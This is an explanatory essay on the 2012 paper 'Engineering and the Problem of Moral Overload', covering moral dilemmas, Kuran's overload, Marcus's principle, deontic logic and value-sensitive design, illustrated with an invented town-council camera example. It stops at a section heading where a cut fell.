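# "Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload": resolving conflicting obligations by design

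## Recognising moral overload, and why weighing values does not end it

"Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload" is a paper in the ethics of technology by Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel (2012), three philosophers at Delft University of Technology. The journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* published it online in 2011 and in print in March 2012 (volume 18, pages 143 to 155). The same issue opens with an *Editors' overview* by Doorn and van de Poel (2011) on moral responsibility in technology and engineering.

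Engineers often have to meet conflicting requirements, such as making a system both safe and efficient, or both secure and private. The usual response is to ask which requirement matters more and to give up some of the other. Van den Hoven and colleagues accept that this is sometimes the only option. But two duties conflict because of how the world happens to be, and engineers can change that. Some moral conflicts therefore have engineering solutions, and van den Hoven and colleagues hold engineers responsible for looking for them.

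### Dilemma, overload and struggle

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the barest description of such a conflict, which philosophers call a moral dilemma. It has three lines:

1. An agent ought to do *a*.
2. The same agent ought to do *b*.
3. The agent cannot do both.

The word "cannot" matters here because, as Beirlaen (2011) explains in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Williams had in mind conflicts produced by facts, not logic. In Beirlaen's example, Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at the gym at seven. The promises are compatible in themselves, and she could keep both if one meeting moved to ten o'clock. Williams set aside the person who condemns all blood sports and also feels bound to go foxhunting, since no conceivable world would satisfy both principles. No invention could resolve the foxhunter's conflict, but an engineer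 might be able to do something about one like Mary's.

The three lines can still look like a contradiction. Suppose that whoever ought to do each of two things ought to do both (logicians call this agglomeration), and that "ought" implies "can". Then Mary ought to keep both appointments, and it is also false that she ought to, because she cannot. Some philosophers conclude that genuine dilemmas cannot exist. Williams instead gave up agglomeration, on the grounds that people in Mary's position think they ought to do each thing, but nobody thinks they ought to do both. Beirlaen objects to giving it up entirely, because ordinary reasoning depends on it. For example, if Smith must either fight or do alternative service, and must not fight, we combine the two duties to conclude that Smith must do the service. Beirlaen would therefore allow duties to be combined only where the agent can perform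 both acts.

Philosophers also disagree about how much the word "dilemma" should cover. Under the stricter definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a conflict is a genuine dilemma only if neither duty overrides the other. Plato's case of a man who borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind does not qualify, because preventing harm clearly matters more than returning the weapon. Van den Hoven and colleagues use Williams's three lines without adding this condition, so their "dilemmas" include cases in which one duty clearly overrides the other.

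The term "moral overload" comes from the economist Timur Kuran. *Moral overload and its alleviation* (Kuran, 1998) begins with a traveller in a roadside restaurant. The bill is $13.64, the customary tip is 15 percent, and the traveller has only fives, tens and fifties. Waiting for change from a fifty would mean losing some sleep, so the traveller leaves $15, a tip of about 10 percent, and drives off feeling a bit guilty towards a waitress the traveller will probably never see again. Nobody will punish the traveller, so the discomfort can only come from conscience.

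Van den Hoven and colleagues restate Kuran's definition formally. It goes in steps:

1. List every option that is physically and practically open to the agent. This is the opportunity set, *X*.
2. For each value that the agent holds, fix a threshold, the lowest level of that value that an acceptable option must reach. Write *v*ₙ(*x*) for the level of value *n* under option *x*, and *t*ₙ for its threshold.
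3. Keep the options that meet every threshold. These form the moral opportunity set: *X*ₘ = {*x* in *X* : *v*ₙ(*x*) ≥ *t*ₙ for every *n*}.
4. See whether anything remains. If *X*ₘ is empty, the agent is in moral overload, and will violate some value whatever she does.

The restaurant example fits. Leaving $15 falls short on fairness, waiting for change falls short on rest, and leaving the $50 bill means a tip of $36.36, which falls short on thrift.

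Van den Hoven and colleagues treat overload and dilemma as having the same basic structure. But overload is slightly broader, as an example in Frank's *What Do We Have to Lose?* (2019) happens to show. Jaap believes that he must attend a protest in the United States, but the flight costs more than he has in the bank. Only one duty is involved, so Williams's three lines do not describe his position. Yet none of his options reaches the threshold, so his moral opportunity set is empty. Kuran's definition therefore covers a lack of means as well as a clash of duties. It also avoids the logical problem with "ought", because it requires only that no option reaches the threshold.

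The philosopher Isaac Levi's account of what he calls moral struggle is more general still. An agent endorses several value commitments, each of which constrains how the agent may evaluate options in a certain type of decision. Moral struggle arises when the agent recognises that a decision is of all those types at once, and the constraints cannot all be satisfied together. The commitments need not be moral. In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) includes professional obligations, economic interests, political loyalties and aesthetic values. A commitment usually does not single out one act. If Jones owes Smith money, his commitment to repaying debts ranks both cash and a check above not paying, but leaves open how cash and check compare.

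Levi adds a step that Williams and Kuran leave implicit: the agent has to recognise which constraints apply, and can get this wrong. In his opening chapter, *Moral Struggle*, he argues that moral knowledge is as fragmentary and open to revision as scientific knowledge, so a person in conflict may need to learn something as well as strengthen their will. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, an article from 2021, discusses choices such as tracing every infected citizen while respecting everyone's privacy. Some of these were false dilemmas, because the people presenting them had missed an inventive way out. Others were real by the time anyone faced them, but only because of earlier decisions, such as cuts to healthcare budgets. A finding of overload is therefore only as reliable as the list of options and the thresholds used to reach it.

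### Three camera plans

Van den Hoven and colleagues discuss the conflict between security and privacy in public places. In an invented example of this conflict, a town council is considering cameras for its centre. Its advisers score three plans from 0 to 10 on each value, and the council considers any score below 7 unacceptable.

| Plan | Security | Privacy | Meets both thresholds of 7? | Weighted sum (0.6 security, 0.4 privacy) |
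|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras everywhere | 9 | 3 | No | 6.6 |
| No cameras | 3 | 9 | No | 5.4 |
| A few cameras | 6 | 6 | No | 6.0 |

No plan passes, so the moral opportunity set is empty. Suppose the council then weighs the two values. It decides that security matters somewhat more and gives it a weight of 0.6, against 0.4 for privacy. The plan to put cameras everywhere now comes first, with a score of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6. Its privacy score is still 3, four points below the minimum the council set.

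Changing the weights does not help. If *w* is the weight on security, the three plans score 3 + 6*w*, 9 − 6*w* and 6. Cameras everywhere wins when *w* is above one half, no cameras wins when it is below, and all three tie at 6 when it is exactly one half. The compromise never wins outright, and every possible winner breaks a threshold. Because a weighted sum always produces a highest score, the council could use one for years without noticing that it had no acceptable plan.

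### Trade-offs, and values that resist them

Weighting is one way to look for the option that is best all things considered. It reduces a decision with several dimensions to one dimension, on the assumption that more of one value makes up for less of another. With the council's weights, a point of security is worth a point and a half of privacy. Sometimes such a trade is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a distinction by the philosopher Lisa Tessman, who calls a moral requirement negotiable if some other good can adequately counterbalance a failure to meet it. Violating a non-negotiable requirement imposes a burden that nobody should have to bear, and no benefit makes up for it. Trade-offs suit negotiable requirements. When a requirement is non-negotiable, they may still identify the least bad option, but they leave what philosophers call a moral residue, which is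 the unmet duty together with the guilt or regret it causes, even when the choice was justified.

Van den Hoven and colleagues explain the resistance to trade-offs by incommensurability. Chang (2013) remarks in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used this word for a jumble of loosely related ideas. Van den Hoven and colleagues separate two of them. Values are formally incommensurable if there is no method for measuring them on one scale, and substantively incommensurable if a gain in one cannot make up for a loss in the other. Their example of the second kind is that no sum of money compensates for the loss of a dear friend, which would be true even if grief could be measured perfectly.

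For the council, the formal problem would be that points of security and points of privacy have no common unit, which makes the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 arbitrary. Better surveys might reduce that problem, but the substantive one would remain, because six more points of security would still not compensate the people on the street for constant filming. Van den Hoven and colleagues think the substantive problem is probably what makes trade-offs fail, and this seems right. It can certainly arise without the formal one. The philosopher James Griffin described a relation he called trumping, in which any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another, and one value can trump another even if both can be measured exactly.

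Specialists often use "incommensurable" in another sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) apply it to two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. The standard example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career as a lawyer and a career as a clarinettist. Suppose neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Some philosophers attribute this to vagueness in the word "better". Chang holds that the careers are comparable by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

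This dispute matters a good deal for ranking designs but less for overload. Even if it were settled and the council had a complete and correct ranking of its three plans, the top plan would still score 3, or 6, on something that needed a 7.

### Kuran's strategies

People have other ways of living with overload, which Kuran sorted into three groups. Van den Hoven and colleagues ask which of these ways are morally respectable as well as psychologically useful.

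One group of strategies temporarily lowers a threshold while the agent keeps her long-term values. In *compensation*, she makes up for a lapse by doing more than her duty next time. The traveller, for example, might tip the next waitress 20 percent. Kuran cites evidence that people do behave like this. Institutions can help, as the Christian absolution of sins does, or the welfare state when social workers care for elderly people whose relatives lack the time. Compensation lets a person live by her values over a lifetime if not in every choice, which is a respectable aim. It works best when the person who lost out receives the later benefit, whereas the traveller's larger tip still leaves the first waitress 70 cents short.

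*Casuistry*, in Kuran's sense, means using a trick to get round a value without formally giving it up. A council might classify its cameras as traffic sensors because the privacy code does not mention them. Van den Hoven and colleagues grant the practice one merit, which is that it keeps the commitment intact for future decisions without anyone feeling guilty in the meantime. But it can also permit unacceptable choices. Casuistry removes the guilt but not the unmet duty, which shows that these two parts of a moral residue are separable.

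In *rationalization*, the agent argues the conflict away. "Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload" gives the example of someone who values both comfort and the environment. The car is more comfortable but the train pollutes less, so the traveller decides that the train is the comfortable choice after all, because one can read on it. Here self-persuasion happens to serve the moral value, and only a preference for the car goes unmet. But a driver who wants to believe that one more car makes no difference could be persuaded in the same way, leaving a moral residue that the driver no longer sees.

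The next group keeps the agent out of the situation. *Escape* means avoiding the choice. *Compartmentalisation* means dividing life, or society, into contexts in which different values apply, so that they seldom meet. Both can be sensible. A person who declines to make a second promise for seven o'clock, for example, has escaped Mary's problem without harming anyone. If avoidance works, no duty is violated and so there is no residue. But van den Hoven and colleagues point out that it can also be a way to neglect one's responsibilities. If the council keeps postponing its vote, the town gets the plan with no cameras, which has a security score of 3, and no one has taken responsibility for it. Compartmentalisation has a similar weakness in a public square, where the same person wants protection and privacy at the same time.

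Kuran's last strategy is *moral reconstruction*, which means revising the values themselves. This is proper if there is an independent reason for it, such as that the value was mistaken from the start or has become outdated. An agent who rightly discards a value no longer has a duty to meet it. Van den Hoven and colleagues call the practice dubious without such a reason. They quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who warned in 1998 that changing a moral code to avoid dilemmas always means weakening it. A moral code exists mainly to make sure that people give enough weight to the interests of others. Hansson therefore considers it "tantamount to an abdication of morality" to let the agent's own distress at a dilemma decide how demanding the code should be. In the camera example, lowering the privacy threshold from 7 to 3 would make cameras everywhere acceptable without reducing the surveillance.

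Van den Hoven and colleagues add to Kuran's list a milder form of reconstruction, which brings the conflicting values under a higher-order value. Their example is sustainable development, which the United Nations' Brundtland commission defined in 1987 as development that meets present needs without preventing later generations from meeting theirs. The commission was responding to the conflict between relieving poverty and protecting the environment. A common aim like this makes sense when each of the original values is recognisably part of it, and it can help people decide what to do. But it seldom dissolves the conflict, because the new value contains the original ones, which may still be incommensurable. A government choosing between a coal plant and a forest will still fall short on one of the original values.

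### What a moral residue proves

Williams and the American philosopher Ruth Marcus both used residue to argue that genuine dilemmas exist. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, for example, must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. On their argument, he will rightly feel guilty whichever he does, and because guilt is appropriate only for a wrong, he does wrong either way.

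The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two objections. The first is that the argument assumes its conclusion. Some painful feeling is certainly appropriate, but it may be regret, which does not require a belief that one has done wrong. An army medic who saves a soldier's life by amputating his leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain and rightly think the operation justified. Insisting that the student's feeling is guilt assumes that he was in a genuine dilemma. The second objection is that people properly apologise or make amends even when they did nothing wrong, such as after breaking a minor promise in order to help someone in need. In a related objection, Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that another reason has defeated.

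These objections are good, and the existence of residue probably does not prove that dilemmas are real. Van den Hoven and colleagues need only the weaker claim that residue gives people an incentive to arrange things so that the conflict does not recur. As a claim about psychology, this is a little too confident. Frank reviews research on nurses who know what a patient needs but cannot provide it because of institutional obstacles. Some become whistleblowers, while others go numb or think about leaving the profession. The claim is easier to defend if it is about the reasons people have, since even the medic, who did nothing wrong, has a reason to see that the next field hospital carries more anaesthetic. This version also does not depend on the difference between guilt and regret. Marcus went further and made avoiding dilemmas a duty in its own right.

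## The argument that engineers ought to make conflicting duties compatible

### Marcus's principle

Marcus stated this duty in her 1980 article "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency". She held that people ought to act so that, if they ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they can do both. Her principle is second-order, meaning that it concerns other duties. It does not determine which of two conflicting promises a person should keep.

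Marcus thought that dilemmas were real, so she had to answer the charge that a moral code which produces them must be faulty. Greenspan (1983) summarises her answer with the case of a doctor who has two patients equally in need, ought to save each of them, and cannot save both. The doctor's moral code is consistent if people could obey all its rules in some possible world. It is also an adequate guide to action if it includes a second-order principle requiring people to avoid such conflicts.

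Duties can be consistent and still conflict in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep a client's disclosures confidential and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. The lawyer could fulfil both duties in a world where clients never lie under oath, but that does not help a lawyer whose client has just lied. Marcus's principle gives the conflict-free world a practical use by making it a goal.

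Van den Hoven and colleagues call the principle regulative, meaning that its "ought" does not imply "can". It sets a goal that people ought to work toward even when they cannot fully reach it. A hospital cannot guarantee that it will never have more emergencies than doctors, but it ought to plan its shifts to make this less likely. If the principle's "ought" did imply "can", the hospital could escape the duty by showing that no perfect schedule exists. But a regulative principle is a poor standard for blame, because the fact that a conflict occurred does not show that anyone did wrong.

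Kuran's strategy of escape is one way to follow the principle. It works for conflicts that agents create themselves, such as Mary's two promises, but not for conflicts that arise from circumstances outside their control, such as that of Sartre's student. For the second kind, van den Hoven and colleagues propose innovation, a strategy missing from Kuran's list, in which a technical or institutional change enlarges the opportunity set.

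### Filling the empty set

None of the town council's three camera plans reached 7 on both security and privacy. Suppose an engineer now offers a fourth plan, in which the cameras blur every face and the police can unblur a recording only with a judge's permission. The advisers score it 8 for security and 7 for privacy. The moral opportunity set now contains one plan, and the council did not have to change the thresholds or decide which value matters more.

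The council still needs its thresholds, though. If *w* is the weight on security, the new plan's weighted score is 7 + *w*. At a weight of 0.6, that is 7.6, one point more than cameras everywhere. But if the council sets the weight above 0.8, cameras everywhere comes first again, despite its privacy score of 3. A council that only compares weighted sums could therefore reject the only acceptable plan.

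An invention can also help without solving the problem. A plan scoring (7, 6) would leave the set empty but miss only one threshold, by one point. Van den Hoven and colleagues count this as reducing the degree of overload.

### Four cases and a hypothesis

"Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload" gives four examples of technologies that let people meet both of two conflicting duties. In one, a parent feels obliged to go to the new neighbours' house-warming party but has a baby to look after and cannot find a sitter. With only the technology of ancient Greece, the parent would have to fail in one duty, but with a baby phone the parent can fulfil both. This assumes that listening from next door counts as looking after a baby, and having the device does not settle how much care is enough.

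In a second example, the council faces a conflict between security and privacy. Van den Hoven and colleagues argue that "smart" camera systems can provide security while their design restricts the flow of personal data. In a third, a state is obliged to destroy an enemy's weapons of mass destruction but foresees that the attack will kill civilians. Precision or non-lethal weapons would ideally let it meet both this obligation and its obligation to spare civilians. Van den Hoven and colleagues caution that this example shows only how military planners reason, and that someone would have to establish independently whether the weapons perform as promised. The same caution should apply to the cameras, whose performance they take for granted.

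In the remaining example, van den Hoven and colleagues write that German environmental technology is among the most advanced in the world partly because the Green Party was very influential in the 1960s and insisted on reconciling economic growth with environmental protection. But there was no Green Party in the 1960s. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The History of Alliance 90/The Greens*, an electoral alliance formed in March 1979, and the party was founded in January 1980 and entered the federal parliament in March 1983. The Environment & Society Portal's *Germany's Green Party* traces it to activists who felt that the established parties of the 1970s neglected their causes.

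The paper may have meant the party's forerunners, since the German broadcaster DW lists veterans of the 1968 student movement among those at the founding congress. But a student movement is not an influential party with an environmental programme. Moving the claim to the 1980s would correct the date but not prove the cause. The paper says that the chance to reconcile growth and the environment arose only because people had explicitly set the two against each other. Supporting that would require ruling out other causes, such as energy prices, or comparing Germany with countries that had no strong Green party.

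Van den Hoven and colleagues hypothesize from these cases that moral residue, combined with Marcus's principle, can and often does drive technological progress. It is plausible that this can happen, but the four cases don't show that it happens often, because they are illustrations picked to fit the idea. Three of them describe what a technology makes possible but not why anyone developed it. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to sample inventions without regard to motive and count how many began with a moral conflict. They would also have to count the moral conflicts that led nobody to invent anything.

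### The argument in symbols

Van den Hoven and colleagues also put their case in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with "ought" and "may". The letters A and B stand for things that someone might do or bring about. OA means that A ought to be the case, MA that A is possible, and N that something is necessarily so. The arrow means "if … then", and ~ means "not". The argument then runs as follows:

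1. **OA → MA** (if A is a duty, A is possible). This holds for logical possibility, because a duty must be permissible and so free of contradiction. It fails for economic, political or physical possibility, since people can have duties that they lack the means to fulfil.
2. **O(OA → MA)**. Where "ought" does not imply "can", it should. It ought to be the case that, if A is a duty, A is possible.
3. **O((OA & OB) → M(A & B))**. It ought to be the case that, if A and B are both duties, it is possible to do both. This is Marcus's principle. The paper treats it as equivalent to the formula for a single duty in line 2.
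4. **~MₛA & MₜA**. What is possible depends on the technology available. A is impossible with an older technology S and possible with a more advanced one, T.
5. **N(MA → T)**. Necessarily, A is possible only if T exists.
6. **O(OA → T)**. From lines 2 and 5, it ought to be the case that, if A is a duty, T exists. The paper reads this as an instruction: if A is a duty, look for a technology that makes it possible.

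For the council, A in the last two lines would be the joint aim of protecting people in the square and respecting their privacy, and T would be the blurring system.

Williams kept "ought implies can" and gave up agglomeration, the principle that two duties combine into a single duty to do both. Van den Hoven and colleagues instead rely on agglomeration and deny that "ought" implies "can" in any practical sense. On their view, Mary ought to keep both appointments even though she cannot.

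### Where the derivation needs help

The paper does not defend several of these steps. The objections to them below, and most of the replies, are not in it.

Replacing A with "A & B" in the formula for a single duty gives O(O(A & B) → M(A & B)). This formula is about one joint duty, whereas Marcus's principle is about two separate ones. Deriving the principle therefore also requires agglomeration, the rule that two separate duties imply a duty to do both. Agglomeration is a theorem of standard deontic logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) shows, so the derivation is valid there. Someone who follows Williams will not accept the derivation, because he rejects agglomeration. Without that rule, Mary's situation satisfies the single-duty formula, because she can go to the airport and she can go to the gym. It violates only Marcus's principle, because she cannot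 do both. Beirlaen's proposed compromise does not help, since it combines duties only when the agent can perform both, and in those cases the principle requires nothing further.

The best reply is to start from Marcus's principle instead. The single-duty formula then follows without agglomeration, by letting A and B be the same duty. If doing A and B together requires T, the principle also leads directly to O((OA & OB) → T). Williams could accept this version of the engineering argument without changing his logic. Those who want to keep agglomeration can adopt a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to a 2002 article by Holbo. On this view, the rules of deontic logic hold only in ideal worlds. In the real world they serve as heuristics, so people in a conflict should look for a permissible option even though there may not be one. This is very close to what van den Hoven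 and colleagues mean by "regulative".

**From a conditional to a duty.** The conclusion O(OA → T) does not by itself establish a duty to bring about T. Developing T would make it true that if A is a duty, T exists, but so would ensuring that A is no longer a duty. The council, for example, could sell the square to a developer, who would then be responsible for its safety. Deriving OT from OA and O(OA → T) in standard deontic logic requires OOA, which means that A ought to be a duty. The axiom OA → OOA would supply this, but standard deontic logic does not include it.

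The meaning of OOA is not obvious. In the first system of Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded modern deontic logic, "ought" attached to names of acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* notes that a double "ought" was therefore ungrammatical, like "running is obligatory is obligatory". But Marcus found rules about rules quite natural, according to 3:16 AM's *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality (2)*, which gives the example of a parent who insists that a child follow the posted rules at a swimming pool.

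In *Does Ought Imply Ought Ought?*, Immerman separates several principles that the axiom might express. The most useful for engineers is that someone with an obligation ought to ensure that it is fulfilled. If Anita ought to walk the dog and is likely to forget, she ought to set an alarm. The alarm is a small piece of technology that helps her do her duty, so the example fits the Delft argument. But one of Immerman's supporting arguments does not apply to engineering, because it assumes that obligations are strictly about things under our direct control, such as intentions, so that nothing stops us from ensuring that we fulfil them. Nobody has that kind of control over whether an invention will work, so for engineers the principle supports a duty to try.

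Another reply does not need the general axiom. An agent may not give up some duties. If the council has no right to give up its duty to protect people in the square, or its duty to respect their privacy, then it may satisfy the conditional only by developing T. When a duty is optional, as the duty to keep a promise is before someone makes the promise, the agent may either innovate or not take on the duty. This seems right, and it stops anyone from satisfying Marcus's principle simply by caring about fewer things.

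The premise N(MA → T) means that A is impossible without T, which is rarely true of any particular device. The parent could take the baby to the party, or the neighbours could hold the party at the parent's house. The council might manage with better lighting and a few more patrols. The natural repair is to replace T with a list of all the changes that would work, and to conclude that at least one of them ought to come about.

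The list should include institutions. In *Designing in Ethics*, a 2017 collection he edited with Seumas Miller and Thomas Pogge, Van den Hoven describes people who each dump a harmless amount of waste into a river and together pollute their drinking water. His solution is an enforceable law that makes each of them responsible, perhaps supported by affordable water treatment. With the repaired premise, the argument is sound more often but less specific. It never shows that anyone must build a particular device, so a camera company could not use it to show that the council must buy its product.

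The step from line 5 to line 6 assumes that whatever a duty requires is also a duty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this assumption causes trouble for anyone who believes in moral dilemmas. If Mary ought to be at the gym and also ought to be at the airport, but cannot be at both, the assumption implies that she ought not to be at the airport. Standard deontic logic does not allow the same act to be both obligatory and forbidden, so many defenders of dilemmas reject the assumption.

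Van den Hoven and colleagues could keep the principle that a duty extends to whatever fulfilling it requires, but limit it to what is required under every possible technology. Protecting the square with the cameras now on sale requires filming recognisable faces, but someone could build a camera that doesn't need to. The duty to protect people then does not create a duty to invade their privacy, and no contradiction follows. The restriction works only for conflicts that some technology could remove, but the paper is about those conflicts.

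### Why engineers?

Even a perfect derivation would show only that a technology ought to exist, not who ought to develop it, because logicians commonly read O impersonally, as "it ought to be the case that". Van den Hoven and colleagues argue that engineers and others who develop technology have a moral responsibility to ensure that what they develop satisfies Marcus's principle. They call this a meta-task responsibility.

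The operator of the camera system has two ordinary tasks, to watch for violence and to respect the privacy of passers-by. The engineer's meta-task is to design the system so that the operator can do both. If the screen shows every face at all times, even a conscientious operator will fail in one of these duties because of choices that someone else made months earlier. A design may enable its users, the client or the engineers themselves to do their duty.

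The paper says little about why the responsibility falls on engineers. One possible argument rests on the distinction between general duties and duties that come with a role. Lifeguards have a special duty to help swimmers in distress because of their abilities and the commitments they made when they took the job. Engineers similarly know how to change the available options, have taken on that work, and are often involved while designs are still easy to change. The comparison also suggests that an engineer who controls the software but not the budget or the deadline has only part of the responsibility. And because Marcus's principle is regulative, an engineer who searches competently and finds no solution has not necessarily done anything wrong.

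Duties can also conflict between people, as when a town's security officer has a duty to keep recordings and its privacy officer has a duty to delete them. Either could fulfil their own duty alone, so neither is in a dilemma, but they cannot both succeed. Marcus's principle, as she worded it, is about what one agent can do. Van den Hoven and colleagues extend it to a collective responsibility to create conditions in which a society can meet its obligations. On that reading, the officers' conflict is also a problem for the designer.

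### Would anyone reject the principle?

In *Designing in Ethics*, van den Hoven presents this way of thinking as a "design turn" in applied ethics. He argues that applied ethicists have mostly asked what a person should do when the options are A and B, and that they should also ask how to create an option C that meets every moral requirement. He likes how engineers respond to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. Engineers tend to reply that nobody should have built a railway like that.

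Norbert Paulo, in a review of *Designing in Ethics*, asks which ethicist before the design turn would have rejected Marcus's principle. Philosophers use trolley cases to isolate a theoretical question, as van den Hoven acknowledges. They can discuss these cases and still want to prevent real dilemmas. Paulo cites Norman Daniels's work on health care as standard applied ethics that already does this. He says it is a caricature to describe applied ethics as limited to fixed options. He also finds the design method very similar to older ones, especially John Dewey's, in which people propose solutions to a moral problem, try them out and revise them.

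Logic supports Paulo's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the axiom O(OA → A), which means that people ought to fulfil their obligations. It is not a theorem of standard deontic logic, but few people would deny it. Since nobody can do the impossible, it implies the paper's formula O(OA → MA), which means that obligations ought to be feasible.

Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory allows no genuine dilemmas. If they were right, two real duties never conflict, and Marcus's principle is true without anyone having to build anything. Van den Hoven and colleagues go further than agreeing with the principle, because they treat it as an instruction. Philosophers who deny dilemmas could still follow that instruction for a different reason. When one duty rightly gives way to another, someone may be left worse off, and a better option would spare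 that person the loss.

Paulo's criticism is mainly about novelty, and he seems to be right about that. The criticism does not count against the duty itself, which looks more secure if everyone already accepts it. The Delft philosophers contribute by turning a principle that ethicists might endorse in passing into a requirement on the people who decide what a system can do, while they can still change it.

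## Finding a design that removes the conflict, and checking that it does

### From a duty to a method

Engineers who accept that they ought to make obligations compatible still need a way to find designs that do so. Van den Hoven and colleagues recommend value-sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and others developed in research on how people use computers. Designers who follow it treat moral values such as privacy, autonomy and justice as explicit aims from the start. They work out what the values mean, study the people the technology will affect, and examine what the technology can do.

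Values are too abstract to guide a designer directly. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) recommends translating each value into norms for the situation at hand, and each norm into specific requirements. These norms and requirements depend on how the designer understands the value. For example, the town council's plan is for cameras that blur every face unless a judge allows otherwise. The plan does well if privacy means secrecy, but badly if it means control over one's own data, because people crossing the square never agreed to be filmed. On a third view, privacy means that information flows only where people in that setting would expect it to, and then the judge's role matters most. The advisers who gave a score of 7 for privacy had therefore already assumed an answer to the philosophical question of what privacy is.

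In 2013, van den Hoven built the duty to innovate into a definition of responsible innovation. In *Ethics for the Digital Age*, van den Hoven (2017) restates it as a process that may produce previously unknown designs, which expand the feasible options for solving a set of moral problems. The designs can be physical, conceptual or institutional, so a new law counts as well as a new device. He says that people ought to innovate now if they cannot meet all their obligations now, but can change the world by innovation so that they could meet them later. The word "can" is hard to reconcile with his view that success is not guaranteed, so the duty is best read, like Marcus's principle, as a duty to try.

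Designers should also start looking early for a design that removes the conflict. They face the Collingridge dilemma, which is that at first they can change almost anything but know little about the consequences, and by the time they know more, they can change much less. Van den Hoven gives two Dutch examples. The upper house of parliament rejected a plan to put smart electricity meters in every home, because readings every seven seconds could reveal what people were doing at home. It also rejected a national system of electronic patient records, after ten years of preparation and an estimated 300 million euros in spending. He thinks engineers could probably have avoided both defeats by taking privacy seriously from the beginning. This is plausible for the meters, since cryptographers had published privacy-protecting designs by 2011, though nobody knows whether parliament would have accepted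 one.

Van de Poel's chapter in *Designing in Ethics*, as Paulo summarises it, describes the search as a cycle. Designers state their goals, develop alternatives, and predict how people will behave under each one. They then evaluate the alternatives, implement the best, and use what they learn to adapt it. Van de Poel regards real dilemmas as "ill-structured" problems, in which nobody yet knows all the options. Unlike someone facing a trolley problem, a designer who finds no option acceptable can therefore go back and develop more.

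### Six methods and Arrow's theorem

In 2015 van de Poel compared six methods for handling value conflicts. He defines a value conflict as a choice in which different options are best according to different values and no value overrides all the others. Such a conflict need not involve moral overload. If one car is slightly safer and another slightly cleaner, the values conflict, but both cars may be acceptable.

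| Method | What the designer does | What the designer must be able to measure or compare |
|---|---|---|
| Cost–benefit analysis | Converts every value into money and compares the totals | Each value in money |
| Direct trade-offs | Decides how much of one value makes up for a loss of another | Differences in each value, in units with a known exchange rate |
| Maximin | Picks the design whose worst score is highest | Levels across values, such as one design's safety against another's freedom |
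| Satisficing | Accepts any design that reaches a threshold for every value | Whether each design reaches each threshold |
| Respecification | Reinterprets the values so that their requirements no longer clash | No common scale, but it takes judgement about what each value means |
| Innovation | Develops a new option | No common scale, but someone has to invent the option |

The last column matters because of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow was studying how to combine the preferences of voters, but his result also applies to design if values take the place of voters. Suppose that designers can only rank three designs on each of three values:

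- Safety ranks them A, B, C.
- Privacy ranks them B, C, A.
- Sustainability ranks them C, A, B.

Two of the three values favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. Ranking the options by a majority of values therefore produces a cycle.

Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majorities. With at least two values and three options, no rule that uses only rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

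1. The rule always ranks all the options, without circles.
2. It works for any combination of rankings.
3. If every value favours A over B, the rule puts A above B.
4. The order of A and B depends only on how the values rank those two, and not on a third option.
5. No single value dictates the result.

Cost–benefit analysis, direct trade-offs and maximin avoid the theorem by using more information than rankings alone. The council did this when it treated a point of security as worth a point and a half of privacy. If the values are incommensurable, that information does not exist. The other three methods need no common scale, but they may not produce a complete ranking. Satisficing, for example, only separates acceptable designs from unacceptable ones. Some value conflicts can still be solved despite the theorem, because a design that is best on every value ranks first under the third condition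 alone, and innovation occasionally produces such a design.

Each method can also go wrong in its own way. The original cost–benefit analysis of the Dutch flood defences treated safety as impossible to measure in money and left out ecology. Under maximin, the council would choose its plan for a few cameras, whose worst score is 6, although that plan fails both thresholds. Maximin would also rule out a seat belt that was slightly less safe than another but left drivers much freer, if safety was the lower score for both. Satisficing has a similar fault, since a design that just misses one threshold loses to one that barely passes them all, even if the first is much better otherwise.

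Van de Poel therefore combines the methods:

1. Use clear moral obligations to set thresholds, and rule out any design that falls short.
2. Look for new designs, even if some of the existing ones pass.
3. If no design passes, consider building nothing, or see whether respecifying a value would help without weakening an obligation. If several pass, choose among them, usually by direct trade-offs.

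This order removes much of the objection to trade-offs, because once every remaining option meets every obligation, giving up a little privacy for more security no longer violates anyone's claim to privacy.

Sometimes even this last choice has no best answer. A proposal from 2022 applies Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. In one example, a reactor scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, while another scores 3 and 9. If both are acceptable and on a par, the decision-makers may commit themselves to one value, say sustainability, which gives them a new reason to choose the second reactor. A commitment cannot justify an option that other reasons rule out, so they cannot choose the second reactor if a security score of 3 is too low.

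Parity therefore helps people choose among acceptable designs but does nothing about moral overload. It also raises the question of whose commitment counts. The 2022 proposal's tentative rule of thumb is that the people affected by the design should make the commitment. That would stop a manufacturer from presenting its own preference as a commitment on everyone's behalf. People may still declare two designs on a par because they are tired of comparing them.

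### A storm barrier and a refrigerator

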